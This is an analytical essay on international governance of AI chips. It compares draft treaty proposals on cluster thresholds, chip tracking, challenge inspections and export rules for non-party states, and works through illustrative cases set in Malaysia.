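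Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, partly because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips that already existed when the tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips might still have no known owner after a thorough effort to trace them. If all of those were H100s, they would be enough for about 1,300 data centres, each at the American limit.

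## How could an international agreement define chips and limit inspections?

No treaty on AI chips exists yet, but researchers have drafted terms for one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wrote fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They want to stop everyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their agreement would limit the computation used to train AI models and track chips to enforce that limit. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. A non-aligned state that stayed out would be a non-party.

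### Counting capacity instead of sorting chips

The draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". The term may also include hardware designed for something else if people can effectively repurpose it. The draft leaves the precise wording to an unwritten annex. Scher and colleagues try not to rely on this definition, because they think no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart had expected inspectors to identify certain chips as AI chips and ignore the rest, as American rules do.

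The 2025 draft instead bases its limit on how much computing power is in one place. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster", which its owner must keep in a declared and monitored facility. This limit is a TPP of 253,184, about one forty-seventh of the American limit on data centres that serve Chinese customers. Two eight-H100 servers in a building are exactly at the limit, and a third would exceed it. Chips in different buildings also count together if fast links connect them or if they share work over a network.

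A set of chips is also covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This test makes a big difference for chips that are slow at arithmetic but have plenty of memory.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Chips needed to pass the TPP limit | Chips needed to pass the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 17 | 17 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 107 | 14 |
| RTX 4070 (gaming card) | about 1,900 | 12 | 134 | 107 |

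Fourteen H20s are enough to meet the memory test, although their combined TPP is only about that of two H100s. The test therefore covers the chip that Nvidia designed to fit under the American thresholds. Scher and colleagues included the test to make it harder to train a model across many small, unmonitored sites.

The drafters chose 16 as the chip limit partly because of the draft's limits on training. The draft requires approval for training runs of more than 10²² operations and bans runs of more than 10²⁴. Running at half of their theoretical 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the higher one. Training DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would take them six years. A lower chip limit would slow cheating further, but the drafters think sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

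Scher and colleagues also argue that the limit would hardly affect consumers, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But an internet café with 110 gaming computers could exceed the memory limit with graphics cards that cost $550 each, or about $60,000 in total. The café would have to declare them only if gaming cards count as AI chips, so the draft still needs to define AI chips, which Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

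### Notice, denial and inspection

Under Article V, members have 120 days to declare their covered clusters, with serial numbers where available, and must update the register at least every 90 days. They must also give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within one country. The move can't go ahead until the coalition's technical body approves it, and inspectors may watch. For a shipment between two countries, the sender and the recipient must also agree with the technical body on the route, who has custody and how to confirm receipt.

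The notice rule has no minimum quantity, so read literally, it could require a company to wait for approval before it sends one faulty chip to a repair centre. The drafters may not have intended this, since the commentary mentions monitoring sales above one H100-equivalent, but Article V would need a similar minimum.

Under Article VI, sales of AI chips to members have a presumption of approval, while sales to non-parties have a presumption of denial. The definition of an AI chip matters again here because an exporter has to classify the chip before it becomes part of any cluster.

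Even if an exporter decides that a chip is not an AI chip, the technical body must authorise and track its sale to a non-party if it was made with 28-nanometre or newer technology. Factories introduced 28-nanometre technology around 2011, and practically every current smartphone has a processor at least that advanced. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one controls exports of non-AI chips.

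Non-parties could still rent AI chips inside member states, where the coalition would monitor how customers used them. This is nearly the opposite of the American rule of November 2026, which restricts chip rentals by Chinese companies even in countries where anyone else may buy the chips. Scher and colleagues add that the coalition could also ban rentals to non-parties if necessary.

#### Challenge inspections

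Routine visits cover sites that a member has declared, while challenge inspections cover sites that another member suspects. Under Article X of the draft, any member can request a challenge inspection if it has credible information, and the host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours of the coalition's decision. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A member can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and both the host and the member that made the request must approve the inspectors.

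The short deadline makes sense for chips because two people with a van could remove three servers in an hour. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country for access to a site.

The two agreements also differ in who can stop an inspection. A challenge inspection under the Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Under the draft, an inspection requires the consensus of the agreement's own Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Each of them could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres, but a country outside the Council, such as Malaysia, could not.

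The Convention also lets the host protect secrets through a procedure called managed access. The host may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in another way. For example, the operator of a data centre in Johor could switch off the screens and still show inspectors the serial numbers on the racks.

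The draft's rules for challenge inspections are less detailed. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and report only what is relevant to the agreement. But another paragraph of the same article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. It is therefore unclear which paragraph would apply to, for example, the customer files of an operator in Johor.

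Members of the Convention never requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another member could strain diplomatic relations. The right to inspect may deter cheating even if nobody uses it, but there is no record of how managed access works at a site where the host is hiding something.

### Conditional supply

A presumption of denial keeps chips away from a non-party but gives the coalition no way to inspect the chips that state already has. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield instead proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to a state unless a new International AI Agency had found that the state complied with the agency's safeguards. Those safeguards would include national rules on training the most powerful models.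 A state that failed the assessment could try again later.

Belfield uses "state-of-the-art" to mean high-end data-centre chips, which he and his co-authors estimated at about one in every 400,000 chips. That is far narrower than a control on everything made with 28-nanometre technology. But the term is vague, because he gives no performance threshold and the best chip of 2024 was no longer state of the art by 2026. An exporter would need a list of chips or a numerical threshold to apply the rule.

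His inspections would also be narrower, covering only the largest clusters. Inspectors might just check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. A registry would record each chip's owner from the factory onwards, beginning with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the chips themselves to control supply. It combines export controls, production quotas and a global registry with a licence that gives each chip a fixed amount of computation. When a chip used up its allowance, its owner would have to apply for more, and the licensing authority could refuse if the chip had been moved to a prohibited country.

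This system could work without sending inspectors into countries outside the agreement. The licence doesn't need an internet connection, and according to the paper, manufacturers could add a basic version to existing chips within a year through a firmware update. But the paper acknowledges that a well-funded opponent might tamper with that version or forge licences. The system would also make a Malaysian hospital that had paid for its chips depend on a foreign authority to keep them running, and its government might object to that even more than to an inspection.

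### How existing agreements treat outsiders

Belfield's proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under Article III.2, members may supply nuclear material and the equipment for it to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material is under international safeguards. Scher and colleagues cite the same article as a precedent for an embargo but leave out this condition. Article III.2 lets non-parties buy if they accept inspections, while Article VI of the draft presumes that they can't buy at all.

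The NPT's text is also less strict for buyers than Belfield's version. It requires safeguards only on the material concerned, whereas he would judge the whole country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a rule closer to his in 1992, when it decided that a buyer must put all of its nuclear sites under safeguards. In 2008 it exempted India, which has never joined the NPT. India opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and kept the other eight closed.

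India's arrangement is a useful model for a non-aligned state because it gave India access to foreign technology in return for inspections at sites India chose. It suits the coalition less well, because the excluded reactors could still serve a weapons programme and the exemption owed much to India's improving relations with Washington.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has different rules for transferring different chemicals to non-parties. Members may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents. Since 2000, the ban has also covered Schedule 2 chemicals, apart from some weak mixtures and consumer products. Members may sell Schedule 3 chemicals, which have large commercial markets, if the buyer's government certifies that the buyer will use them only for permitted purposes and won't pass them on. The certificate must also include the quantities and the names of the end users.

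An agreement on chips could copy this division by barring the largest shipments to non-parties, allowing smaller ones with a government certificate, and exempting gaming cards in retail boxes. No foreign official would have to visit the buyer of a small shipment. The certificate would depend on the buyer's government being truthful, so it would be little use if that government were behind the diversion.

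The 2015 Iran deal created a procurement channel for sales to a country that suppliers distrusted. A company that wanted to sell Iran certain nuclear-related goods had to ask its own government to send a proposal to the UN Security Council. A working group of the deal's participants reviewed the proposal, normally within 20 working days, and the Council then had five working days to object. Iran had to let the exporting state check how the buyer used any dual-use goods.

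| Agreement | Buyer | Can the buyer get the goods? | Who can check afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article III.2 | State without nuclear weapons, including a non-party | Yes, if the material is under safeguards | International inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedules 1 and 2 | Non-party | No, with small exceptions | Nobody under the treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 3 | Non-party | Yes, with a certificate from its government | The buyer's own government |
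| Iran procurement channel | Iran | Yes, case by case | The exporting state, for dual-use goods |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Any state | Yes, if the state complies with the safeguards | A new AI agency |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Non-party | Presumption of denial | Nobody with a right to enter |

The procurement channel handled only several dozen proposals in its first five years. A chip agreement would have to handle many more, so case-by-case review would be practical only for large orders. Such a procedure can also end when the political bargain behind it collapses, as the channel did in 2025 along with the rest of the deal.

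### Why a non-party doesn't have to open its doors

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty does not create "obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". Under Article 35, a treaty obligation binds a third state only if that state expressly accepts it in writing. The United States and India have not joined the Vienna Convention, but governments generally treat the rule as binding on all states.

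Under the rule, members of a chip agreement may refuse to sell to Malaysia, because that restricts only what the members do (although trade law may limit it), but they can't give themselves a right to enter a Malaysian data centre. The draft is largely consistent with this rule. Its 20-inspection limit applies to members' territory, and the coalition's council can do no more than ask non-parties for information.

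The coalition therefore needs some other legal basis for a visit. One option is a supply contract in which the buyer agrees to admit an auditor and loses future deliveries if it refuses. The contract binds the buyer but not the Malaysian government, which could still forbid foreign officials from inspecting. The government might be more willing to accept a private auditing firm.

Another option is a separate agreement with the host government. Scher and colleagues suggest this for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but whose legal status makes it hard to include in treaties. Taiwan already admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement with Malaysia could list particular data centres and define what inspectors may look at.

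The Security Council could also impose inspections, as it did on cargo going to and from North Korea. China could block them today if it were the target, but would have no reason to if it were leading the coalition. Russia, Britain or France could still veto them.

#### Protective actions

Article XII of the draft would let a member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state is developing superintelligence, or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the member has to try other measures first, such as sanctions. It also has to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat has ended.

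The article explicitly covers non-parties, and the evidence it requires may be easier to find than expected, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A Malaysian company that trained a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would exceed the main limit threefold. The draft would then presume the company was building something that could destroy humanity, even though Malaysia had never accepted the limit.

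Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether it allows force against an attack that is merely imminent. Training a language model is much further from an armed attack than the cases governments usually argue about. Members could promise not to retaliate against each other, as Article XII provides, but that wouldn't remove Malaysia's right under the Charter to be free from attack.

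The power to seize chips could also apply to cargo. Three eight-chip servers in one container count as a "covered chip cluster" under the draft's definition because they are in the same place. But members would still need the flag state's consent to search a container on a non-party's ship on the high seas.

### A clause and three cases

A narrower agreement could use one definition for exporters and another for inspectors. The following clause is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the proposals:

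1. An exporter needs approval to sell a non-party any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also needs approval for slower chips if the sale would bring the total TPP at the buyer's site above 253,184.
2. A buyer in a non-party may have up to 253,184 TPP at a site if its government provides an end-use certificate. To have more, its government must agree to inspections of that site.
3. Inspectors may count and identify only the chip models in a public annex, as it stood when the host government agreed to inspections. They may not read customer records.
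4. Chips that pass through a non-party travel under seal, and only that state's officials may open the container there.

#### A listed chip for a university

Suppose a university in Malaysia, a non-party, wants to buy 64 H100s. The chips' combined TPP is about 1.01 million, four times the limit. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the seller would face a presumption of denial, though the university could rent chips abroad. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the outcome would depend on whether Malaysia as a whole complied with the safeguards and whether 64 chips were a "large quantity".

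Under the illustrative clause, the university could buy two eight-chip servers with a certificate. To buy all 64 chips, it would need the Malaysian government to agree to inspections of one computer room. Inspectors could check every serial number in an afternoon. They wouldn't learn whether a professor was letting a company in Shanghai use the chips, because the clause bars them from seeing customer records. A supplier that worried about this could ask for usage logs in its contract.

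The site rule has a loophole. The university could put two servers on each of four campuses and connect them with fast cables, keeping each site at the limit. The draft's definition would count the linked servers together, but somebody would have to inspect the network to discover that they were linked.

#### A new chip that isn't on the list

A start-up then releases an accelerator with a TPP of 9,000, which nobody has added to the annex. The exporter still needs approval, because the chip's TPP is above 4,800. With a certificate, the university could have 28. If it wanted 40, inspectors would have to be able to count them, but Malaysia has agreed to inspections only for the models in the older annex. The supplier would have to wait until Malaysia accepted the new annex.

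The delay is needed to let Malaysia decide what it has agreed to. The chips stay in the factory in the meantime, so the coalition loses little. But the annex could grow every few months, and Malaysia might have to go without the newest chips if it refused an update.

Slower chips are harder to control. Sixty-four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each would total 256,000, just above the limit. If the university bought 32 from each of two suppliers, the suppliers might not know about each other's sales. The clause would therefore work only with a shared registry of deliveries, like those proposed by Belfield and by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

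#### Chips passing through a port

Twenty servers are going by sea from Taiwan to Indonesia, and their container changes ships in Port Klang, Malaysia. Taiwan and Indonesia take part in the agreement, but Malaysia doesn't. The exporter records the serial numbers of all 160 chips and seals the container. Foreign inspectors have no right to open it in Malaysia, so Indonesian officials check the seal and the numbers when the container arrives.

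If one server is missing, it could have disappeared in Taiwan, at sea or in Port Klang. Malaysian customs can investigate under Malaysia's own permit rules, which already cover American AI chips in transit, but the agreement doesn't require customs to investigate or share its findings.

The members can avoid the problem by choosing another route. Under the 14-day notice rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body could refuse to approve the stop in Port Klang. If it refused the stop for every shipment, Malaysia would lose business without having broken any rule. But losing one server out of twenty wouldn't justify demanding a right to search every container in the port.

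### Objections from non-aligned states

A non-aligned state could object most strongly to how the coalition makes decisions. The United States and China would appoint the head of the technical body and approve inspections, and could amend the agreement without the other members' consent. The two countries would also judge whether a Protective Action was justified. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States could block a finding against itself after bombing a data centre in another country.

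Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China lead in AI and that no agreement would work without them. They think a small council can respond faster, and they allow for adding other states. This explains why the two countries might insist on such terms, but not why Malaysia should trust them. Adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that states can't vote in their own case would fix part of the problem without slowing the council down.

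The agreement would also divide states into those that may own powerful chips and those that may not. Belfield acknowledges that critics have called the NPT unfair and arrogant for similar reasons, and names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as buyers that might resent his proposal. He answers that American export controls already affect the whole market, and that his agreement would at least give an excluded state a way back in.

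That is a good argument for a state with no better offer, but the Emirates have since got one without a treaty. In July 2026, the United States loosened its controls on them in return for investment and other cooperation. Rich states may prefer to bargain directly, while poorer ones would have more to gain from published conditions that apply to everyone.

Joining the coalition would solve the supply problem, but under the draft, a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and either hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a state from joining, building up its supply of chips and then leaving to race ahead. They point to North Korea, which left the NPT and went on to build nuclear weapons. A government considering membership would still have to ask whether its companies should invest billions in chips they could lose after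 a change of policy.

The draft covers chips that a non-party already owns in the least detail. A data centre in Johor, Malaysia, may have bought 10,000 H100s legally before the agreement began. Article I would reserve such chips for members, but the draft includes no compensation for the owner and no procedure for accepting inspections without joining. An arrangement like India's, with inspections at agreed sites in return for spare parts and new chips, would give Malaysia a reason to let inspectors count the chips.
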